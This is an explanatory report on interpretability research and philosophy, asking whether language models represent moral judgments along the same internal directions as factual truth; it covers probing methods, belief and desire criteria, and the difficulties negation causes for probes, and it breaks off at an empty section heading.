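# Whether language models encode moral judgments in the same representations as factual beliefs

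## The question and the concepts it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turn text into long lists of numbers and compute with them. Researchers can find patterns in these numbers that differ between true and false statements, and patterns that differ between good and bad actions. They can then check whether these are the same patterns.

A current language model will agree that "Paris is in France" and that "Torture is wrong", but we can't tell from its answers how it reached them. It may have a single internal feature that marks both sentences as correct. Or it may have one feature that tracks whether a sentence matches the facts and another that tracks whether an act is good or bad, with the two combining only at the end, when the model has to produce a "yes". The answers are the same in either case, so telling the two apart requires looking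 inside the model.

No one can check the wrongness of torture on a map, as they can the location of Paris, and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether "Torture is wrong" states a fact or expresses something closer to disapproval. A language model learns to talk about both subjects from the same body of text, and nothing in that process obviously forces it to treat them alike or differently.

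### Inside the model

A language model's basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), a philosophical paper on whether such systems have beliefs and desires, uses the prompt "The cat sat on the". The model assigns a probability to every token it knows, including "mat" and "banana". It first converts each token in the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that encodes that token alone. Many layers then revise the vectors in turn, and at each layer a token's vector can take in information from earlier tokens. By the last layer, the vector for the final "the" contains enough information about the whole phrase to predict the next token.

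The residual stream is the vector that passes from layer to layer for a given token. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, describes it as a shared channel. At any point it equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so a late layer can use what an early one added. An activation is the value of this vector for one token at one layer. Activations last only while the model is processing a text, whereas the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed from one prompt to the next.

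A single number in the list often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed combination of the numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow through the space of possible activations. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) recount the classic example, from older work on word vectors, in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Subtracting the vector for "queen" from the vector for "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man", as though one direction represented gender. A truth direction would work the same way, with true statements towards one end of the arrow and false statements towards the other.

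Language models do not represent every concept as a direction. In some models the days of the week lie around a circle, which no single direction can describe. There is a great deal of evidence that some concepts are directions, but each case has to be checked. For example, a set of word vectors that solved 75% of one collection of analogy puzzles solved fewer than 30% of a larger collection. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the layer, the concept and the test sentences. This also applies to any claim that truth and morality share a direction.

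Researchers usually find a direction by training a probe, a simple classifier whose only input is the model's activations. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) collected a model's activations for true and false sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" and trained probes to tell them apart. They then tested the probes on other kinds of sentences, such as translations of Spanish words. A probe's transfer is how well it works on a kind of statement it wasn't trained on, and it is the main tool for comparing factual with moral statements.

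A probe's results depend heavily on which distinction the researcher looks for. A well-known example is Othello-GPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When other researchers looked for a direction in its activations that separated white stones from black, their probes were right in only 62–75% of cases. When they looked instead for "my stone" versus "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%. The activations did encode the board, but by a different distinction from the one a human observer would have tried first. A model might likewise organise moral statements by some feature that "right" and "wrong" describe only roughly.

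A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe could recover the list of Othello moves from the activations and compute the board from it, even if the model never did so. To rule this out, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see how its output changes. One method, steering, adds a direction to the activations. For instance, strengthening one feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet pushed its text towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Marks and Tegmark instead swapped activations between runs. They saved a model's activations from a run on the true claim that Toronto is in Canada, then inserted them one at a time into a run on the false claim that Chicago is in Canada. At a few positions, including the full stop at the end of the sentence, the swap pushed the model's verdict from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swapping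 a feature that only an outside probe could read would not have had that effect.

Erasure is the opposite operation. It removes one or more directions to test what depends on them. For example, a researcher could erase the direction that separates true from false claims about cities. If a probe can then no longer distinguish right from wrong actions, the moral information must have depended on the same direction. If the probe works as well as before, it must have relied on something else.

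The last technical idea is post-training. A developer first trains a model to predict text, which produces a base model that is good at continuing a document but poor at conversation. In post-training, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and the developer adjusts its weights to make highly rated responses more likely. Developers also try to instil values at this stage. Anthropic, for example, says that *Claude's Constitution*, its statement of the character and values it wants its models to have, plays a "crucial role" in training. A moral direction in a finished chatbot could therefore come from the large amount of moral talk in ordinary writing or from post-training, and comparing a base model with its post-trained version helps to separate these two sources.

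### Belief, desire and moral judgment

Philosophers commonly divide states of mind that are about something into two families, one containing beliefs, suspicions and expectations and the other containing desires, wishes and hopes. They usually tell the two apart by whether the state of mind has to match the world or the world has to match the state of mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes the difference in terms of success: a belief is true if the world is as the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be as the person wants it. If I believe that it is raining and step out into sunshine, my belief is wrong and I should drop it. If I wanted rain, I am disappointed, but my desire is not mistaken. Philosophers call this contrast "direction of fit", a term unrelated to directions in activation space.

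Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration of direction of fit. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if the man buys margarine when his list has butter, the mistake is in what he bought, whereas if the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record. This distinction is hard to turn into a definition. Sobel and Copp (2001) retell the story in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* while arguing against such definitions. Any test on a language model needs more concrete criteria than a metaphor.

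In a model, the parallel contrast is between representing what something is like and representing how good it is. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ice cream, which a system may represent as cold (a description) or as good (an evaluation). The paper reports a direction in two models that predicts which tasks the model will choose, and in one of the two, steering along it changed the choices. That direction looks more like a desire than a belief, but it also separates true statements from false ones, so we can't label a direction "truth" or "preference" just from the data used to find it.

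None of this requires deciding whether language models have minds. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats belief as a description that is justified if it helps predict a model's various outputs, and leaves open what would justify saying that a model has beliefs in the full sense. This report uses "belief-like" and "desire-like" in the same limited way.

The same division underlies the long dispute about moral judgment. Cognitivists hold that moral statements express beliefs and can be true or false, just as statements about cities can. Non-cognitivists deny this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, they hold that someone who utters a moral sentence typically expresses an attitude more like desire, approval or disapproval. A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that saying "Stealing money is wrong" is like saying "Stealing money!!"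 in a tone of disapproval. On that view, the word "wrong" attributes no property to stealing, so the sentence can't be true or false.

A judgment can be a belief without being true. Error theorists, for example, agree with cognitivists that moral judgments are beliefs, but hold that all of them are false because the world contains no such property as wrongness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* compares them with atheists, who accept that "God exists" purports to state a fact but think that it fails to. So if a model turned out to mark "Torture is wrong" exactly as it marks "Paris is in France", an error theorist could accept that finding, because it would concern how the model encodes moral judgments and not whether they are true.

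### Three possible answers

The evidence has to distinguish between three accounts. If the representation is shared, one direction separates correct from incorrect statements on any subject, including morality. If the representations are separate, factual truth and moral judgment each have their own direction or directions, with no common structure between them. If there is a mixture, one direction works across subjects, while others work only for facts or only for morals.

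If language models use the same representation for moral and factual judgments, a probe trained only on statements about geography should classify moral statements nearly as well, and erasing the probe's direction should severely impair both kinds of judgment. If the representations are separate, the probe should do little better than chance on moral statements, and erasing the factual direction should not affect moral judgment. If they are partly shared, we should see something in between, such as partial transfer and a moral probe that still works after the shared part is erased.

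Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, defend the mixed answer for truth in general. They compared five kinds of statement, ranging from definitions ("A triangle has three sides") through facts about fictional worlds ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") to conduct that most people regard as ethical ("I told the jury the correct information"). Part of their argument is that a probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a blend of general and specific directions, so its failure elsewhere does not show that no general direction exists. For example, probes trained on their five kinds of statement did barely better than chance at spotting cases in which a model gave up its own answer to agree with the user. A single probe trained on everything together handled those cases well, which showed that a common direction existed and the narrower training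 had missed it.

A factual probe that also works on moral statements may be tracking something other than truth that the two kinds of statement have in common. For example, "Paris is in France" and "Torture is wrong" are both true, if moral statements can be true, but most people would also readily agree with both.

Even factual statements do not always share a direction with one another. Marks and Tegmark found that, in a mid-sized model, the direction from false to true for sentences of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for sentences of the form "x is smaller than y". In a model several times the size, both kinds of sentence shared a direction. Both kinds are factual, so a gap between moral and factual statements means little until one knows how large the gaps are between different kinds of factual statement in the same model.

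### Why the answer matters

Developers deliberately train values into models and would like to know what form those values take. If a model represents "Deceiving people is wrong" the way it represents a fact, then evidence and argument may affect that judgment as they affect its other beliefs. Developers might then be able to correct a mistaken value by explaining the mistake. Anthropic wants Claude to approach moral questions with the same rigour and humility as empirical ones, which makes most sense if the model's moral judgments can respond to reasons. But a user could also exploit that responsiveness with a clever but bad argument.

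If trained values are more like preferences than beliefs, argument may not change them. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu, following David Hume, defends a version of this idea about people. He argues that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire is among its premises. Someone who wants to stay healthy can reason their way to wanting to exercise, but facts about exercise alone would not create that desire. If a model's honesty worked like this, it would be harder to argue the model out of it or into it, and fixing a bad value would probably take further training.

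The answer also matters in practice, because some researchers hope to use truth probes as lie detectors for AI systems, or to steer models towards honesty. If moral judgments lie along the same direction as truth, such a probe might react to a model's disapproval as well as to its falsehoods, and steering a model towards honesty might also change its moral judgments.

How a model stores a value is a separate question from how that value responds to argument. People hold some beliefs against all the evidence and are occasionally argued out of a desire. A value stored like a belief is plausibly more open to argument, but testing this means giving the model arguments and measuring which of its answers change.

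## What would make a moral representation belief-like or desire-like

Suppose a probe finds a direction in a model's activations that separates "Stealing is wrong" from "Stealing is fine". The direction might encode a belief that stealing is wrong, a preference against stealing, or some other property that wrong acts share. It helps to set the standards for each reading before seeing the results, because it is easy to describe almost any result as confirming one reading or another.

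### Four conditions for a belief

You can find out whether someone thinks rain is more likely than sunshine tomorrow by offering them a choice between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if the sun shines. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the dollar and may not care about money, but researchers can read and edit a model's internal states far more easily than a person's. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses in generating text. Their four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

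Accuracy means that the representation is mostly right on questions whose answers we would expect the model to know. The reasoning is that, if models have beliefs at all, their true beliefs should help explain why they perform so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting someone who speaks an unknown language. You would start by assuming the speaker is right about whether there are chairs in the room, and leave monetary policy for later. The truth of the test sentences therefore has to be well settled, which excludes "Humans have free will" and much of the rest of philosophy.

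It is hard to measure a probe's accuracy on sentences like "Stealing is wrong" because there is no agreed answer key for morality. Neither error theorists nor non-cognitivists would label the sentence true. A researcher could use only moral claims that nearly everyone accepts, but a probe could then get a perfect score by detecting that nearly everyone accepts them. Factual sentences have a version of this problem too. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that, on any usable set of sentences, being true will coincide with properties such as being "true and believed by most Westerners". Researchers can partly fix this for facts by adding truths that most people get wrong. They can't do the same for morality without taking a side, because they would have to decide which widely rejected moral claims are true.

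Herrmann and Levinstein consider a weaker standard, on which a belief only has to be reasonable given the model's evidence. They reject it because reasonableness is harder to test than truth and explains less of a model's success. The weaker standard wouldn't help much with moral judgments anyway. A model trained on most of the internet has excellent evidence of what people think about stealing, but philosophers disagree about whether that is evidence about whether stealing is wrong. The model also needs only to represent what people think to predict their writing and get good ratings from them.

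Coherence is easier to apply because it doesn't require an answer key. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model should not be confident of both. In the moral case, a representation that gives "Stealing is wrong" a high score should give a similar score to "It is wrong to steal" and a low one to "Stealing is not wrong". It should also give a high score to "Stealing is wrong and Paris is in France", which requires moral and factual claims to share a scale. Probes can fail such checks. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier found that probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts dropped to 40–60% once the data included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". But coherence alone is too weak to identify a belief, because a representation of "Most Westerners believe this" would also be roughly coherent and pass many of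 the same checks.

Uniformity requires the same representation, decoded in the same way, across different subjects. A direction that stored truth for both geography and morality, but with true and false reversed for morality, would not meet this requirement. Whether moral and factual judgments share a direction is therefore a question about uniformity. A lack of uniformity would not show that moral judgments are desires. Herrmann and Levinstein allow that a model might track truth with different mechanisms for different subjects, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of belief.

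The last condition is that the model uses the representation as a belief when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should stop recommending an umbrella and perhaps recommend a newspaper instead. Similarly, pushing "Stealing is wrong" towards falsehood should soften what the model says about a shoplifter and change the reasons it gives. But we can't infer what the model will do from the belief alone. A truthful model and a deceitful one would both benefit from accurate beliefs but would write very different things, and a model could believe that stealing is wrong, not care, and help to plan a burglary.

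Researchers can also test for belief from the outside. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder put 16 questions to each model about each of 500 cases, for example whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then supposed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all the answers about a case. For decisions with stated costs or odds they used the formula

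logit Pr(act) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

where logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), α and β are fitted constants, and τ is the probability above which the instructions make acting worthwhile. If missing a sick patient is twice as bad as an unnecessary test, τ is one third. For the most capable models, a formula fitted to some ways of stating the stakes also predicted decisions under a way it had not seen, such as betting odds. Its ranking scores were close to 1, where 0.5 is guessing.

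The formula separates belief from stakes, so evidence should change z and a change in the stakes should change τ. One could run the same test with "this act is wrong" as the unknown, since the method infers z from the model's answers and doesn't require knowing whether the act is wrong. But a single number that predicted all of a model's moral verdicts might measure how strongly the model disapproves, so a good fit would show that the verdicts are consistent with one another without showing what kind of state produces them.

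### Conditions for a desire

Gilg and colleagues set three conditions for an evaluative representation, meaning one that encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context. It must predict the model's preferences across tasks and contexts, its response to a given option must change when the model's evaluation of that option changes, and steering along it must change the model's choices.

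The condition about change rules out the most obvious false positive, a probe that detects only the subject of a task. If a model likes maths problems, such a probe could predict many of its choices by recognising maths. The probe would give a maths problem the same score after an instruction made the model dislike maths, whereas an evaluative representation would give it a lower one. For theft, a desire-like representation should predict that the model avoids tasks that involve stealing, weaken if an instruction makes the model favour theft, and change which tasks the model picks when researchers steer along it. None of these tests involves truth, so there is no counterpart to accuracy.

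Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper with Gilg, weighs arguments for and against attributing desires to AI systems in a chapter called *Desire in AI*, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. One consideration is that developers train many such systems by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and that psychologists associate similar kinds of learning with human and animal desires. In 2022, Butlin argued that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and that systems trained by supervised learning, which trains them to match given examples, are not. If that is right, a base model that has only learned to predict text is unlikely to have desires, and any desire-like representation of theft should appear or grow stronger in post-training.

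In the earlier *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) also distinguished desires from basic drives, drawing on experiments on incentive learning. A rat that learned to press a lever for food while hungry will often keep pressing at much the same rate when full, until it has eaten the food while full and found it less rewarding. The rat's valuation of the food is separate from its hunger and can lag behind it. A similar distinction might apply to a chatbot that declines any request containing the word "steal". If it also declines to discuss stealing a base in baseball, it probably has something more like a reflex than a preference about theft.

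Butlin's 2020 paper *Directive Content* asks how to distinguish an instruction to perform an action from a description of that action as having a certain value. An internal state that leads a model away from theft might mean "don't do this" or "doing this is bad", and only the second could be true or false. If the model acts on its descriptions of value, both kinds of state could meet all three of Gilg and colleagues' conditions, so a state that meets them could still be a belief.

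### Wrong, called wrong and disfavoured

When a model processes "Stealing is wrong", it might represent any of at least three things: that stealing is wrong, that people call stealing wrong, or that the model itself disfavours stealing. The second is an ordinary factual belief about human opinion, and it could support fluent moral talk without any moral judgment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating these systems as human, describes a related "facsimile problem": it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data.

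Acts on which the three representations could differ, such as downloading pirated films, are better test cases than stealing, for which all three would give the same result. A researcher can find such acts without knowing whether they are wrong, by asking the model whether each act is wrong, whether most people think it is wrong, and whether the model would choose to help with it, then keeping the acts for which its answers differ. The researcher can then check which of the three answers a direction matches across those acts.

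Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used a design of this kind for facts. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin and compared claims the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. Both sorts of claim are false by today's knowledge, so truth can't explain a difference between their scores. A moral version would hold the model's own verdict fixed and vary how many people share it.

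The table shows how each kind of representation should behave in five tests. The score is the probe's output for "Downloading pirated films is wrong", and a high score means the probe places the sentence on the "wrong" side. Representations of wrongness and public opinion are belief-like, and representations of disfavour are desire-like.

| Test | Wrongness | Public opinion | The model's disfavour |
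|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence that piracy costs film workers their jobs, with persona and instructions unchanged | Score rises | Little change unless the evidence suggests that opinion has shifted | Little change unless the model already disfavours job losses |
| A survey in which most people accept piracy, with no other news | Little change | Score falls | Little change |
| A persona or instruction that favours piracy, with the facts unchanged | Little change | Little change | Score falls |
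| Steering the score upwards | Harsher verdicts; choices change where the model acts on its verdicts | Higher estimates of how many people condemn piracy | The model avoids tasks that involve piracy; its verdicts may stay the same |
| Adding the premise "If piracy is wrong, so is lending a pirated copy" while steering upwards | The model also concludes that lending is wrong | The premise alone does not lead to a new verdict on lending | No new verdict on lending, though the model may avoid that too |

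The survey test is the best way to separate wrongness from public opinion, and the persona test is the best way to separate disfavour from the other two. "Little change" is a matter of degree, so the moral results need a factual baseline from the same model. Sturgeon and colleagues provide one for personas. They trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on conversations in the character of a historical figure until it identified itself as that figure about 98% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 that of true ones, the scores of falsehoods the character believed rose by only 0.05. When only a prompt set up the character, the probe consistently gave higher scores to falsehoods the character would have believed than to matched ones the character would have rejected. A moral direction that moved by a similar amount would be about as stable as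 the model's representation of facts.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether a model used a claim as a premise. They presented an assertion as the model's own, then asked a question whose answer depended on it. After the in-character training, the model reasoned from the character's false beliefs only 34.5% of the time. After training on narrow harmful examples that make a model misbehave broadly, it reasoned from the false statements in 82% of tests, and false claims about historical atrocities moved 0.28 towards the true end of the scale. So probe scores and use in reasoning can rise together, and researchers could look for the same pattern in moral claims.

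Passing the premise test would not refute non-cognitivism. As *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) points out, non-cognitivists accept that people reason about morality, and some, called quasi-realists, try to explain this reasoning in terms of attitudes. The test still distinguishes a representation that the model uses in inference from a simple dislike of one kind of task.

Steering results need the most care, since changing the model's verdict can change its choice, and vice versa. The experiment should include choices with no moral difference between the options, such as one between two dull spreadsheets. If adding the direction to one spreadsheet's description makes the model avoid it without calling it wrong, the direction appears to represent disfavour. People usually work harder for something they want, so a fuller test of desire would also measure the quality of the model's work.

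### Objections to the classification

Many people doubt that language models have beliefs or desires. One argument is that a model only predicts the next word, so it can't know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth in some areas because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text.

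The doubt about desires is harder to answer. The talk abstract *Desire homuncularism*, which builds on late work by Daniel Dennett, proposes that complex desires must be built from simpler ones, and refers to systems that seem not to "really care". On that view, a direction that controls a chatbot's choices would not be a desire unless it were built from simpler forms of caring. Goldstein and Levinstein think the answer depends on whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive.

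Other theories require less. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) notes that this view does not require consciousness or sentience. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories allow beliefs and desires in language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with other components. But its argument relies partly on such agents storing their beliefs and plans as English sentences, so it does not show that a direction in a model's activations is a desire. The tests in the table don't depend on settling this dispute, since they classify representations only as belief-like or desire-like.

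A different objection is that one state may be both. Some philosophers think there are "besires", single states that represent the world and also motivate action. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* presents the idea as a challenge to the Humean theory that motivation always requires desire. Alex Gregory goes further, arguing in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* that desires are beliefs about what we have reason to do. Moral judgment is a natural candidate for this double role. Motivational internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges stealing to be wrong must have at least some motivation not to steal, while externalists think a person could make that judgment without having any such motivation.

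Belief-likeness and desire-likeness are best scored separately, so that a representation can rate highly on both. A direction that responded to evidence, supported inference and also drove choices would be both belief-like and desire-like. Researchers could then test whether the two roles are separable. If erasing one direction left the model's moral verdicts intact but removed its reluctance to act against them, that would suggest two states that normally work together.

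Gregory's view does weaken the evidence test, because if desires are beliefs, we can't distinguish them by whether they change in response to evidence. McCormack (2023) replies in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity* that Gregory overestimates how much desires respond to evidence. If McCormack is right, the test is still somewhat useful. But the example in the table has a problem even if Gregory is wrong, because news about job losses will affect any preference that already concerns jobs. So I would put less weight on the evidence test than on the survey, persona and inference tests.

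The remaining objection is that the classification depends on the persona. A helpful assistant and an evil character might judge theft differently, and it's unclear whose judgment the researcher is measuring. In *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin consider whether the mind, if there is one, belongs to a single running instance of the model or to a persona. The persona test assumes that an instruction to play a thief changes the model's desires but not its beliefs. If the thief is a separate subject, it may believe that theft is fine.

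New evidence can cause the same confusion. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that language models' beliefs depend far more on context than those of humans or animals, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. A model that reads about an invented piracy survey might therefore act as if it lived in that world without revising the beliefs it holds outside that role.

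These are good reasons to state results for a particular model, persona and context, but not to give up on the classification, because the kind of representation can stay the same while its content varies. Gilg and colleagues found that a preference direction learned from the default assistant partly carried over to other personas, including an evil one with very different preferences. That direction is desire-like under both personas, although they favour different things. Researchers can also use prompts that change only a taste, such as "you adore cheese", which gives a character no new view about theft, and they can run factual statements through every prompt alongside the moral ones. If an instruction to play a thief shifts the representation of "Paris is in France" as far as that of "Stealing is wrong", the change probably has little to do with morality.

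## Writing the test statements and training a probe on them

Every test in the previous section starts from a number that a probe gives to a sentence such as "Downloading pirated films is wrong". To produce that number, a researcher writes and labels statements, chooses the token and layer at which to read the model's activations, trains the probe on some topics, and tests it on others. Researchers have worked these steps out fairly well for factual statements, but the first step is still the hard one for moral statements because it isn't obvious what a label on a moral sentence records.

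### Factual statements

Researchers who need clean factual data usually follow the example of Marks and Tegmark, who took "true" to mean factually accurate and nothing more. They used only simple, uncontroversial sentences that the model very probably had the knowledge to judge. Each set of sentences used one template and one topic, so little besides truth varied within it. The sets differed in topic and structure, with some adding "not" and others joining two claims with "and" or "or".

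Marks and Tegmark put much of their effort into removing clues that had nothing to do with truth. For the city sentences, they kept cities of more than 500,000 people and dropped any that shared a name with another on the list. Each city appeared in one true and one false sentence. They sampled the countries for the false sentences in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, most sentences ending in "China" would have been true, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that word. Marks, who speaks Spanish, checked the translation set by hand and deleted words with more than one good translation.

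Marks and Tegmark also checked whether their truth probes were only detecting how likely a sentence is to appear in text. They built 10,000 passages that ended in either the model's most likely next token or its hundredth most likely one. Probes trained on these passages did well on the Spanish translations, where a sentence's truth and its probability correlated at 0.95. They did worse than chance on some negated sentences, where the correlation is negative. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. So the truth probes were detecting more than plausibility. Marks and Tegmark did not try to separate truth from being widely believed or uncontroversial.

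### The token and the layer

A ten-token sentence in a 32-layer model gives 320 activations, and the researcher has to pick one. Most use one from the last token, because only there can the model have combined information from the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark chose the full stop based on their swapping experiments. When they used the last word instead, sentences sometimes clustered by that word, so true and false sentences ending in "China" were grouped together.

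One common way to choose a layer is to find where the average distance between true and false sentences is largest relative to the variation within each group. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, found that this ratio peaked clearly at layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. In the older Llama-2-7B, only the Spanish translations showed a peak.

Comparing moral and factual probes at a single layer can be misleading. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B. Probes for simple city sentences were almost perfect by layer 4, but probes for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" and for sentences that required counting several cities became accurate much later. If a model works out moral verdicts late, a researcher who looked only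 at the best layer for geography would find no moral information and might wrongly conclude that the two kinds of judgment are separate. Poulis and colleagues also found that instructing the model to judge correctness changed the probe's direction, so moral and factual sentences need the same prompt.

### Training and scoring

The simplest probe is the difference of means. Let x be an activation, μ⁺ the average activation of the true training sentences and μ⁻ the average of the false ones. The direction is the arrow from the false average to the true one:

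θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

score(x) = θ · x

The dot product θ · x multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when x lies far in the direction of θ. Researchers usually subtract the overall average μ from every activation before computing it.

A logistic probe finds its direction w by trial and adjustment. It turns each score into a probability:

p(true | x) = σ(w · (x − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

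Training adjusts w to minimise the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] over the sentences, where y is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one. This loss is large when p is close to 1 for a false sentence or close to 0 for a true one.

The two probes can point in different directions even on the same data. If the model also represents how famous a city is, and its fame direction overlaps slightly with its truth direction, logistic regression will tilt w to cancel out the effect of fame. This helps it sort the training sentences but moves w away from the truth direction. The difference of means makes no such correction and stays closer to the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark compared the two by adding each direction to a model's activations for false Spanish translations and measuring how much this closed the gap between the model's answers to false and true sentences. In Llama-2-13B,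 with both probes trained on city sentences and their negations, the difference of means closed 85% of the gap and the logistic direction 33%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 81% and 61%.

However, the difference of means from the "likely text" passages closed 70% of the gap in the 13B model, although the probe built from it was generally poor at telling true from false. Marks and Tegmark suspected that the direction had this effect because truth and probability are closely correlated in the Spanish sentences. A direction can therefore change a model's verdicts without being a truth direction, and the same caution applies to steering a model's moral verdicts.

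Most studies score a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If you pair each true sentence with each false one, the AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the true sentence scores higher, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives three true sentences scores of 3, 2 and 0, and three false ones 1, −1 and −2. The true sentence scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. An AUROC of 0.5 means the probe ranks the sentences no better than chance, while a value near 0 means it ranks them almost perfectly but backwards.

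AUROC measures only ranking. A factual probe might score every moral sentence low enough to classify it as false and still have a perfect AUROC, if every true one scored slightly higher than every false one. Studies of whether moral and factual sentences share a scale should therefore also report accuracy at the factual cut-off.

Marks and Tegmark trained each probe on a random 80% of one set, tested it on the remaining 20%, which had the same kind of sentence, and then tested it on all the other sets. Probes trained only on sentences comparing two numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy in the two larger models. To check that the probe itself wasn't producing the result, Bao and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random weights and trained four kinds of probe on it. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 with the model's real weights.

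### The trouble with "not"

Probes with high accuracy on held-out topics can still fail on negated sentences, so that accuracy is weaker evidence of a truth direction than it once seemed. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) trained probes on six topics in LLaMA 30b. On negated sentences from a seventh topic, general science, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the probes were only 37% to 41% accurate. Adding the original science sentences and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

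A probe with no information would have scored about 50%, so the lower scores mean that the probes were detecting a real feature that pointed the wrong way on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this feature may be what they call "close association". "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a probe that detects this feature would label both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true.

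Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that uses no truth labels, which would be useful for morality, where people don't agree on the correct labels. The method, contrast-consistent search, trains a probe to give a sentence and its negation confident, opposite scores. At the last layer the probe did this almost perfectly, with average scores of 0.97 for the plain sentences and 0.04 for the negated ones. But it was 55% accurate at telling true sentences from false ones, because it had learned to detect the word "not".

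An explanation came from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*. On their account true and false sentences separate along two directions. One, g, points from false to true in every sentence. The other, p, points from false to true in plain sentences and from true to false in negated ones. A probe trained only on plain sentences finds the sum, g + p. A true negated sentence lies along g − p, and the probe's score for it is

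(g + p) · (g − p) = |g|² − |p|²

If p is the longer arrow, the score is negative and the probe ranks negated sentences backwards. If g is longer, the probe works on both plain and negated sentences. Training on both kinds together lets the researcher find g separately from p.

Later work suggests that the balance between g and p depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, p explained about 0.38 and g about 0.1. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on plain city sentences had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, g and p explained about the same amount. In the middle layers, g explained more than p, and the probe trained on plain sentences transferred well. Poulis and colleagues therefore interpreted the two-dimensional picture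 as one stage in a transition across layers.

How well a probe generalises also depends on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain sentences and tested them on negations in six topics. The probes failed on all six in Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They attributed the failures to the weaker models rather than the probing method. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low bar, but the trend matches Marks and Tegmark's finding that probes generalise better in larger models.

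Probes can probably handle negation in simple factual sentences if the model is capable and the researcher looks at the right layers. Researchers studying moral sentences should therefore include negations such as "Stealing is not wrong" in the data from the start and test the probe on them separately.

### What a moral label records

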